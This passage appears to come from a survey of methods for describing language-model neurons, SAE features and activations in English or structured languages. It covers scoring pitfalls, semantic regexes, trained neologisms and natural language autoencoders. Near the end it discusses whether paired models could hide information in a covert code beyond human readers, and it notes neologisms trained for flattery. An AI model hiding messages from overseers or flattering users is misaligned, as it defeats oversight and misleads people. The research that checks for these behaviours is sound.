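Huang and colleagues tested the method on its best results, using 300 neurons drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8. They checked separately for the two ways a description can be wrong.

To find cases that a description covers but the neuron doesn't activate on, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each. To find cases that the description leaves out, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

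This audit produced the average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier, and an average F1 of 0.56. The descriptions contain some information, since randomly paired descriptions and neurons had an F1 of zero. But the correlation between GPT-4's scores and F1 was −0.1. All the neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, but within that range a higher score did not indicate a more trustworthy description.

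One neuron described as "days of the week" was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". The days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them, as in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". The description therefore named a common type of example but missed the grammatical pattern that many of the examples shared. "Words after 'on'" would not be fully correct either, because Huang and colleagues list "a music class every Wednesday evening", which has no "on", among the successes for the original description.

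GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron was about as active when the adjectives were swapped for opposites such as "major", "enormous" and "profound". Presumably it responds to the size of a change in either direction. Huang and colleagues, who ran this test, found at least six cases involving opposites among 100 descriptions that had missed some activating inputs. Most of the missed inputs were unrelated to the description, although they often formed a sensible concept of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

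### How a half-wrong description can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two sets of results with a calculation. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If a test includes both years equally often, the description's precision is 0.50.

The original score came from ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was highly active and five chosen at random. The top five contain "2000", where the description is correct. The error comes to light only if "2001" also turns up. If *n*% of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is:

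1 − (1 − *n*%)⁵ ≈ 5*n*%

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", *n* is 0.1 and the chance that a test includes such an excerpt is 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the description makes no mistake and can score a perfect 1. A test would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including at least one with "2001".

The calculation slightly understates the original test's chance of catching the error, because it ignores the possibility that one of the top five excerpts mentions both years. But the random excerpts would still seldom reveal the error. Huang and colleagues instead generated examples from the description itself, which guarantees that about half the test cases contain "2001".

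Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 scoring methods for weaknesses of this kind. Their illustration is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision score | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

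For a neuron that responds to pets, the description "animal" gets the same recall score as "pet", and "dog" gets the same precision score. In one of the most common tests, people judge whether a description fits a neuron's top images. This measures only recall, so it would not catch an overly broad description like "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested whether each method's score fell when they made correct descriptions too narrow, by randomly deleting half of their labels, or too broad, by adding extra ones. Only five methods passed both tests, including F1, IoU and correlation. But correlation failed when they calculated it from a mixture of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues had, so the problem was the choice of test text rather than the formula.

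### Descriptions as a guide to what neurons do

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, whose descriptions covered about 80,000 neurons in total. For each concept, they set two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as completing "The capital of Canada is" or converting miles to kilometres.

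They then carried out interchange interventions on groups of neurons. If a group carries the location, giving it the activations from a sentence about another country should make the model name that country's capital. They compared three ways of choosing the group:

- at random;
- by the score of descriptions that mention the concept;
- by how closely a neuron's activations followed examples of the concept.

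Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions mostly did no better than randomly chosen ones, as mentioned earlier. For numbers, the descriptions beat random choice but still did far worse than choosing neurons by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect, so the relevant neurons could be identified, but GPT-4's descriptions pointed to the wrong ones. Even the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

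### From neurons to sparse-autoencoder features

Because no short phrase describes a polysemantic neuron well, researchers turned to SAE features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe these features automatically. For each feature, the model reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

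The choice of excerpts affects what the description covers. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest-activating excerpts gives short, specific descriptions that fail on weaker activations. Using excerpts from every level of activation covers more, but can make descriptions too broad to be informative. For GPT-2 XL, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that including weaker excerpts lowered the score, understandably, since half the test excerpts were among the strongest-activating and so favored descriptions of those.

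Paulo and colleagues also changed the test. A feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of text, so they mainly wanted to know whether a description separates active passages from inactive ones. They proposed several cheaper tests, including these two:

- Detection presents whole passages to a language model and asks which ones activate the feature, given the description.
- Fuzzing marks certain tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active.

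Scoring a description with both fuzzing and detection can reveal what it lacks. A description that names the right word but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. For example, suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers. The description "the word 'bank'" would get this result.

However, both tests usually choose their inactive passages at random, so they have the same weakness that Huang and colleagues had calculated. EleutherAI, the research group that built this system, acknowledges that such tests favour recall and are a weak check on precision. It expects the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

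Some features are easier to describe by their effect than by their cause. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description of its inputs worked well. To test a description of a feature's effect, they change the feature while the model writes. A good description should become less surprising to a second language model after that model reads the altered text. The strength of the change must be fixed for a fair comparison, because a strong enough change could force the same few words every time, an effect that is trivial to describe.

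### Scores with newer describing models

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared several models' descriptions of the same features. They also trained a model to describe a feature from the feature's direction. During training, this model proposes several descriptions, another model writes texts to match each one, and the first model learns to imitate the description whose texts activate the feature most.

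The table gives generative accuracy as a percentage. This measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature, and is closest to the precision score. He et al. tested two layers in each network.

| Describing model | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 and 28 | 34 and 28 | 38 and 16 |
| GPT-5 | 39 and 49 | 54 and 47 | 35 and 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 and 49 | 56 and 50 | 44 and 19 |
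| SAEExplainer | 46 and 55 | 58 and 52 | 54 and 27 |

The best result for each layer ranged from 51% to 86% on a separate test of how well descriptions capture the inputs that activate a feature. The range was 40% to 77% for descriptions of a feature's effect on the output.

These figures are not directly comparable with the F1 of 0.56 from the earlier audit, because the units, networks and tests all differ. The 300 neurons also had to reach a minimum score to be included, while the features in the later audit did not. Still, descriptions from even the best model had generative accuracies of only 27% to 58%, so a reader today should expect many texts that fit a description to leave the feature inactive.

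A description of a feature can sound reasonable but be of little use. GPT-4o-mini described one feature in Gemma-2-9B as responding to coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. This was true of the feature's examples but much too broad, and a text about an HTML button, written to fit the description, gave an activation of 0. The model from He and colleagues instead named the programming language Dart and several of its components, and a text that mentioned them gave an activation of 135.5.

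The training method used by He and colleagues has the opposite bias because it scores a description by the strongest activation that any of its texts produces. A description can therefore get the maximum score by naming one strong trigger, even if it omits the feature's other uses. Their model also leads the table partly because it was trained on nearly the same thing that the table measures.

### The describing model, the units or English

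Scores could be poor because the model writes bad descriptions, because neurons and features are the wrong units to describe, or because English is poorly suited to describing them. Later results give some indication of how much each contributes.

Accuracy also depends on the model that writes the descriptions. With the same features and language, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised generative accuracy by around 20 percentage points in the two smaller networks. In Gemma-2-27B the gains were small, and in one layer GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Letting the model revise its descriptions also helps. OpenAI reported higher scores when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. *SAGE* (2025) extends this to SAE features, using an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature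 and tests them over many rounds, in part because a single attempt tends to miss features that respond to more than one pattern.

People wrote better descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons than GPT-4 did, but their descriptions also scored low. Atkinson and Feucht also discuss a test by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, in which a language model had to describe artificial units with a known meaning, such as "contains sarcasm". Each unit's output rises as a text gets closer in meaning to its phrase. The model recovered the right description for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when it had less suitable text or the output was noisy. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the 88% is too high, because the example texts came from the same dataset as the phrases. Still, language models seem fairly good at finding a short description when one exists, which suggests that many real neurons don't have one.

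The best evidence against neurons as units of explanation comes from Bills and colleagues themselves. They searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that are easy to describe, alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it better. These directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons, even though the same model described both in the same language. However, the search optimized the score directly, and the network does not necessarily use the directions that are easy to describe.

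SAE features avoid this circularity because training selects them for how well they reconstruct activations, not for how easy they are to describe. But they do not remove the problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that many features are still polysemantic even when they don't appear to be. The descriptions for one layer of Gemma-2-27B also remained poor no matter which model wrote them. In Huang and colleagues' causal tests, the units did not fully explain the poor results, because choosing among the same neurons by their activations worked much better than choosing by their descriptions.

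The case against English is harder to assess, because these experiments never change the language while keeping everything else the same. Oikarinen and Weng come closest, describing a vision neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. Neuron 136, for example, might become 3 × "snow" + 1 × "dog" (the weights are invented). When they replaced the neurons' activations with predictions from these sums, the scores were more than three times as high as with existing single-phrase descriptions. The sums are a small formal language, but each term is still an English word, and another network has to judge whether the concept it names is present. The sums are also longer than the phrases they replaced, so a longer English description, such as "strongly active on snow and skiing, weakly on dogs", could achieve some of the same gain.

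Huang and colleagues partly blame English, because its vagueness makes many descriptions hard to test. Their data offer some support. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had an average precision score of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. It is usually clear which words have a certain spelling, although such patterns may also be simpler for a neuron to follow. But vagueness cannot account for most of the errors they counted, because they had removed the ambiguous sentences beforehand. Thursday is clearly a day of the week, for example, and English can express a further condition such as "usually after the word 'on'".

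## Ambiguity in English descriptions, and structured languages as a remedy

Some descriptions of neurons are too ambiguous to be judged right or wrong until someone decides what they mean. Huang and colleagues quote one that GPT-4 wrote for a neuron in GPT-2 XL: "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This could mean that the neuron responds only to periods, or that it also responds to question marks and exclamation marks. The description's score depends on which reading the tester chooses, as with "small even numbers" for the invented digit neuron.

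### Ambiguity, vagueness and dependence on context

Huang and colleagues name three properties of English that cause this kind of trouble:

- Ambiguity means that a phrase has several separate meanings. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could refer to words that begin with those two letters, such as "animal", or to words with a negative prefix, such as "inactive".
- Vagueness means that a phrase has no clear boundary. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might extend to the ingredients of pizza, to all Italian food or to both.
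- Dependence on context means that the same words cover different cases in different situations. A number between 1 and 10 can usually be 10, but a town between Paris and Lyon can't be Lyon.

One description can have more than one of these problems. In "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", the word "mostly" leaves the number of exceptions unclear, and "2000s" could mean a decade or a century. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which rarely has a clear limit. Even the simple phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" is ambiguous about its endpoints, which Huang and colleagues chose to include.

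They don't regard these properties as defects of English in general. People can describe a complicated world with a fairly small vocabulary because they stretch words to fit new cases and use context to work out what was meant. When a misunderstanding would be serious, they talk it over. A reader of an automatic description has no person to ask. The reader can now easily ask the model that wrote it, but the reply would be another description that also needs testing, and asking about 300,000 neurons would be a lot of work.

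A restricted version of English, similar to the controlled languages Kuhn surveyed, might avoid some of these problems. But Huang and colleagues point out that people would need training to read it correctly, which removes one of the main reasons for using English. They conclude that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may serve better.

They had already done something similar in their own tests. GPT-3.5 was unreliable about spelling, so they wrote a program to decide which words fit descriptions of spelling. A program can check whether "animal" begins with "an", but nobody has an equally definite test for whether lasagne is related to pizza, so a programming language would help least with the vaguest descriptions.

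Many ambiguities are also easy to fix in English. For example, "full stops but no other punctuation" is clear. The argument for a formal language is therefore strongest when a model writes descriptions in bulk and nobody checks the wording.

### A pattern language for features

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language designed for this purpose. It is named after regular expressions, or regexes, the patterns programmers use to search text. An ordinary regex can find every number that follows a dollar sign, but it matches only characters, so it cannot look for "a kind of flower". Semantic regexes can also refer to meanings. Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of SAE features in several models and extended the language until it could describe every feature they had examined.

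A pattern is built from three basic parts:

- A symbol is an exact string. `[:symbol running:]` matches only "running".
- A lexeme is a word in all its grammatical forms. `[:lexeme run:]` matches "run", "ran" and "running".
- A field is a range of related meanings. `[:field run:]` matches "jog" and "sprint".

There are four ways to restrict or combine them:

- Context limits a pattern to a topic. `@{:context politics:}([:lexeme run:])` matches "she ran for office" but not "I run marathons".
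- Sequence puts one part directly after another. `[:symbol run:][:lexeme fast:]` matches "run fast" and "run faster".
- Alternation allows either of two parts. `[:symbol run:]|[:symbol walk:]` matches "run" or "walk".
- Optionality, written as a question mark, allows a part to be missing. `[:lexeme run:][:symbol very:]?[:symbol fast:]` matches both "run fast" and "run very fast".

Anyone who translates "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" into this language has to choose between a broad reading, `[:field sentence-ending punctuation:]`, and a narrow one, `@{:context end of a sentence:}([:symbol .:])`. The narrow reading needs the context because the symbol alone would also match the decimal point in "3.5".

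One description from Boggust and colleagues' tests is "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". The corresponding pattern, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, requires "p.m." directly after a time. The English description could also refer to any hour of the afternoon or evening, and one person in their study read it that way.

### How the patterns compared with English

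To compare the two languages, Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 SAE features from each layer of GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma-2-2B. For English, they used two existing prompts, the first based on the method of Bills and colleagues and the second on that of Paulo and colleagues. For semantic regexes, they added a short definition of the language and some worked examples to the second prompt. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results.

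Each pair of scores in the table is for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, the latter with the smaller of two feature lists. Clarity measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature more than random texts do. Detection is the whole-passage test described earlier. Purity is high if nearly all the passages that match a description activate the feature. The steering score measures how much better a description fits the model's text when the feature is strengthened than when it is switched off.

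| Measure | English, Bills prompt | English, Paulo prompt | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 and 0.34 | 0.70 and 0.59 | 0.68 and 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.79 and 0.78 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.81 and 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.71 and 0.69 | 0.78 and 0.77 | 0.66 and 0.58 |
| Steering | 0.46 and 0.38 | 0.52 and 0.49 | 0.37 and 0.38 |
| Median length in characters | 55 | 139 | 41 |
| Identical when repeated | 12.2% | 0.0% | 33.6% |

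Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are on par with English, which is a generous summary of their results. Across six measures and three lists of features, the better English method had the higher average in 17 of 18 comparisons. In five of the 18, a statistical test showed that semantic regexes were at most slightly worse than English. The claim holds for clarity, and semantic regexes often beat the weaker English method, but they did clearly worse on purity. This is surprising because a precise language should be good at excluding cases that don't belong.

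The language may not be the only cause of the difference. The better English method used 20 example passages per feature, while the patterns were based on ten. GPT-4o-mini had also been trained on far more English and sometimes misread the new notation, both when writing patterns and when judging them. But English still scored higher on purity, 0.86 to 0.74, when the stronger GPT-4o wrote and judged the descriptions for 520 features of GPT-2 small.

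The patterns are much shorter than the English descriptions. For a feature that is active on the string "54", the pattern contained only that string, while the English description added that the number might be a year or a time and was often related to events.

Structured descriptions are also more consistent than English ones. Boggust and colleagues described the same features five times from different samples of text, and the patterns were identical in about a third of cases. This consistency makes it easier to spot features that have the same function. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B respond to the token "Advertisement". Their patterns were the same, but their English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

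The measure favours the patterns, because two English phrases can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. But most repeated patterns were not identical either. One reason is that the definition of a symbol doesn't specify whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit", so GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed both and sometimes only one.

### What readers made of the descriptions

Boggust and colleagues also tested 24 AI specialists from their own organisation on 12 features of GPT-2 small. Each participant saw English descriptions of three features and patterns for three others. For each feature, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation, so a high score meant that the participant understood the feature's boundary.

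On nine of the 12 features, participants did as well with the patterns as with the English descriptions, or better. One feature is active on forms of "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction". One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because it predicts nothing, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The pattern, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, omitted this distracting detail. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who saw the pattern included "p.m." in their phrases.

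English descriptions did much better on two features. One is active on days of the week within full sentences. The pattern `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description, "days of the week indicating specific events", prompted longer phrases, which activated it more. Neither description mentioned full sentences, so the English one was more helpful but no more accurate.

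The study is small, and its authors treat it mainly as a source of qualitative insight. It included only features for which both descriptions were already accurate, so it shows that people can use a good pattern but does not measure how often they would be given one.

The study weakens the objection that a formal language requires special training. The participants had read only a short introduction with one example, and they asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the patterns. But they all worked with language models, so people with no technical background might find the notation harder.

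The notation and its brevity don't help much with polysemantic features. A simple case such as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]` is odd but readable. For a more complicated feature, GPT-4o-mini produced a long list of alternatives that included "by", "last", "then", an opening bracket and an arrow, all in the context "syntax". Each item is exact, but a reader can't tell from the list what the feature represents. With enough exceptions, the formula for the invented digit neuron would have had the same problem.

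### English words inside a formal structure

Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that activates on the names of famous musicians, such as "Taylor Swift". Its pattern is `[:field musician:]`, from which a reader would wrongly expect "guitarist" to activate it strongly too. They propose extending the language so that a pattern can specify "musician.name".

That would fix this example, but the definition of a field causes the difficulty. A field matches "semantic variants" of a word, and the examples include "jog" for "run" and "blue" for "color". A guitarist is a kind of musician and Taylor Swift is a particular musician, so both seem to count as variants of "musician". Even if the language separated names from kinds, somebody would still have to decide whether an actor who once released a song is a musician. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini made these decisions when it judged the patterns.

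A semantic regex therefore has a formal structure, but much of its content is English. Sequence and alternation have only one reading, which removes the ambiguity of "specifically", but "musician" is still vague, and so is "politics" in a context. Mu and Andreas's formulas also depended on human labels, but those labels had already been applied to a fixed set of photographs, whereas a field has no such set of labeled examples.

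Patterns also depend more on English in later layers. Boggust and colleagues wrote patterns for 1,000 features per layer and found that later layers, where the features are more abstract, needed longer patterns with more fields and fewer lexemes. They use this as a measure of how complex the features are. It also means that the formal part of the language determines less of a pattern's meaning in those layers.

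### New words for a model's concepts

Semantic regexes take their vocabulary from English, so they have no short way to name a concept for which English has no word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that both seem to share will differ in detail.

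An existing word can hide this difference. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Readers of that name will tend to assume that the neuron tracks sentiment as people understand it. A new word, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind them that its meaning is still unknown.

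Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a longer description in ordinary words would be enough. They accept that this may be possible for any concept, but compare it to describing a house each time instead of saying "house". A single word is shorter and can be combined with others, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming a concept that somebody already understands but, as they acknowledge, the name doesn't explain the concept to someone who doesn't.

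The method teaches a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training changes only the new token's embedding. All other weights stay the same, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used. Each training example is a request containing the word, with a wanted and an unwanted answer.

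Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give the quantity that training minimises in a later version of the method. Let *g* be the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the wanted answer, and *h* the same change for the unwanted answer. The loss is then:

−log σ(0.2(*g* − *h*)) − log σ(0.2*g*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

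At the start, *g* and *h* are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If *g* rises to 5 and *h* falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. Without the second term, training could widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the unwanted one fell further.

Hewitt and colleagues tried three words on Google's Gemma model:

- A word for length replaced "ensure" in requests for answers within a given range, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the limits with the ordinary word, but did so much more often with the new one.
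- A word for diversity made repeated answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The new word raised this chance considerably.
- A word for "good" was trained on the answers that Gemma itself had rated highest and lowest. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to its answers to requests for an "extremely good" response, with the new word in place of "good", and 3.2 when the request was for an "extremely not good" one.

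Length and diversity are human concepts that already have names, so those two experiments show that a new word can control a model better than an old one. Only the third experiment concerns one of the model's own concepts. People learned from reading the answers, rather than from the word itself, that Gemma seemed to rate effusive language highly and that the negated word produced a refusal, which Gemma often rated lowest.

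### Asking a model what a new word means

People can ask a model what a trained word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts with Gemma-3-4B, then asked the model for synonyms and for answers to a twelve-part questionnaire. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an English description. The researchers then replaced the new word in a request with the description or a synonym to see whether it had the same effect.

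The table shows some of the results. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from the model's usual ones, and 100% means they showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | English description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
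| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In most cases, a paragraph of English was about as effective as the new word. That isn't strong evidence against new words, because the training examples came from English instructions, so English was bound to be able to express these concepts.

A matching effect also doesn't show that a description is correct. The description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to include misspellings. Such replies are certainly wrong, which may be why the score exceeded 100%, but the description would give a reader a poor idea of the training examples.

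When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. If a model can use an ordinary English word in a sense that people don't share, its descriptions may mislead readers even when the wording seems clear.

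Park and colleagues tested the method on another model, Mistral 7B, with similar results. A new word for short answers reduced the average length from 303 words to 53, and the plain English instruction used to produce the training examples reduced it to 55. For answers suited to children, the English instruction scored 6.9 out of 10 and the new word scored 6.1. Using both new words together weakened the effect of each, and the suitability score fell to 4.1, not far above the 3.0 scored without any instruction. This counts against the claim that new words combine like ordinary ones, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially when they trained the words in a wider range of sentences.

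Their most relevant test used a concept with no everyday name: answers that Gemini considers more probable than a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the request instead. So a new word can convey a concept that would be hard to define, at least from one model to another. But new words don't always work. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used them to label bad behaviour in training data, so that models would not show the behaviour once the word was removed. This succeeded for reckless advice but failed for flattering agreement and harassment.

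In all these experiments, the model had to learn the word. Chess offers better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. These players were already among the best in the world, and Hewitt and colleagues expect a new word to be useful only when its concept lies just beyond what people already understand.

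## Text trained to carry a network's internal state

The descriptions so far each cover one unit or one new word. It is harder to describe everything a layer represents at a given moment, such as what the toy activation (3, 4) stands for on a particular sentence. In a language model, such an activation is a list of thousands of numbers. Several groups have trained language models to take such a list as input and generate text about it.

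### Explainers trained on known answers

Some of these explainers learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. In one example from LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, a user asks an assistant to talk about logical paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The researchers take an activation from the conversation and train a second model to answer questions about it, such as how the assistant engages the user. They know the correct answer from the user's request. Karvonen and colleagues, who named such models activation oracles, found that they answer better after a first round of training on more general tasks. Li, Guo and colleagues similarly trained models to describe features, using ones that were already labeled.

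All of these methods need labelled data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) consider this the methods' shared limitation. Researchers can label an activation only if they know what it contains, so the training covers a narrow range of cases.

The question itself can also skew the results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. An oracle can build its answer from the question instead of the activation. One oracle responded to a question about bypassing electronic locks with an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

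Researchers also have to know what to ask. An early version of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and it is hard to think of a question about its activations that would have led researchers to the cause.

### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided labels by testing whether a second model could rebuild the activation from its description alone. If it can, the description must carry much of the activation's information. They call this system a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder learns to turn its input into a code and the code back into the input. A sparse autoencoder's code is a list of feature coefficients, while an NLA's code is a few short paragraphs of English. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

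An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model under study reads some text. The researchers take its activation *h* at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe a vector, with *h* (rescaled) in place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages.
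3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads the text without seeing *h*. It outputs its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
4. Both models change in a way that should reduce the loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns by supervised learning, with a description as its input and the original activation as the correct output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is words, and training can't turn "rabbit" into "mouse" through a series of small changes. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

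This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense when they received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one, focusing on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to turn the activation into the summary, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of these summaries. Some early runs without this initial training ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving.

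The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose half of all activations are (1, 0), for cats, and half are (0, 1), for cars. Guessing the average, (0.5, 0.5), gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. A reconstructor that returns (0.95, 0.31) for cats and (0.31, 0.95) for cars has a squared error of about 0.1, so it scores 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

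The warm start typically gave a score of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. Reinforcement learning raised the score for Google's Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to test whether it has any connection with what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line ending in "rabbit". The word "rabbit" already appeared several times in the description of the activation at the line break. Earlier research using a different method had also found that another Claude model planned this rhyme in advance.

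The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", then ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs, Δ, gave them a direction from one plan towards the other. They added it to the model's activation at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at only about half, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

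Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random change. The word "penalized" doesn't name an answer, so the edit must have worked less directly. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment on the public version of Opus 4.6.

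Descriptions also helped explain the Russian answers. In one conversation, they mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the training data. In another case, where the model ignored a tool's result, a separate method supported the NLA's account.

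The researchers also ran five tests on activations whose content they could work out from the text. For three Claude models, scores rose as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6's accuracy on one test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests do not show that the descriptions provide any information beyond what is in the text.

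Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with three kinds of fact that a model may encode but can't report well: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for each fact in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable reader would gain less from the descriptions.

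The two halves of an NLA could still develop a hidden code that puts information in the choice or order of words, where a human reader would miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

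### False details

NLA descriptions often contain plainly wrong details. The description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Researchers call these invented details confabulations.

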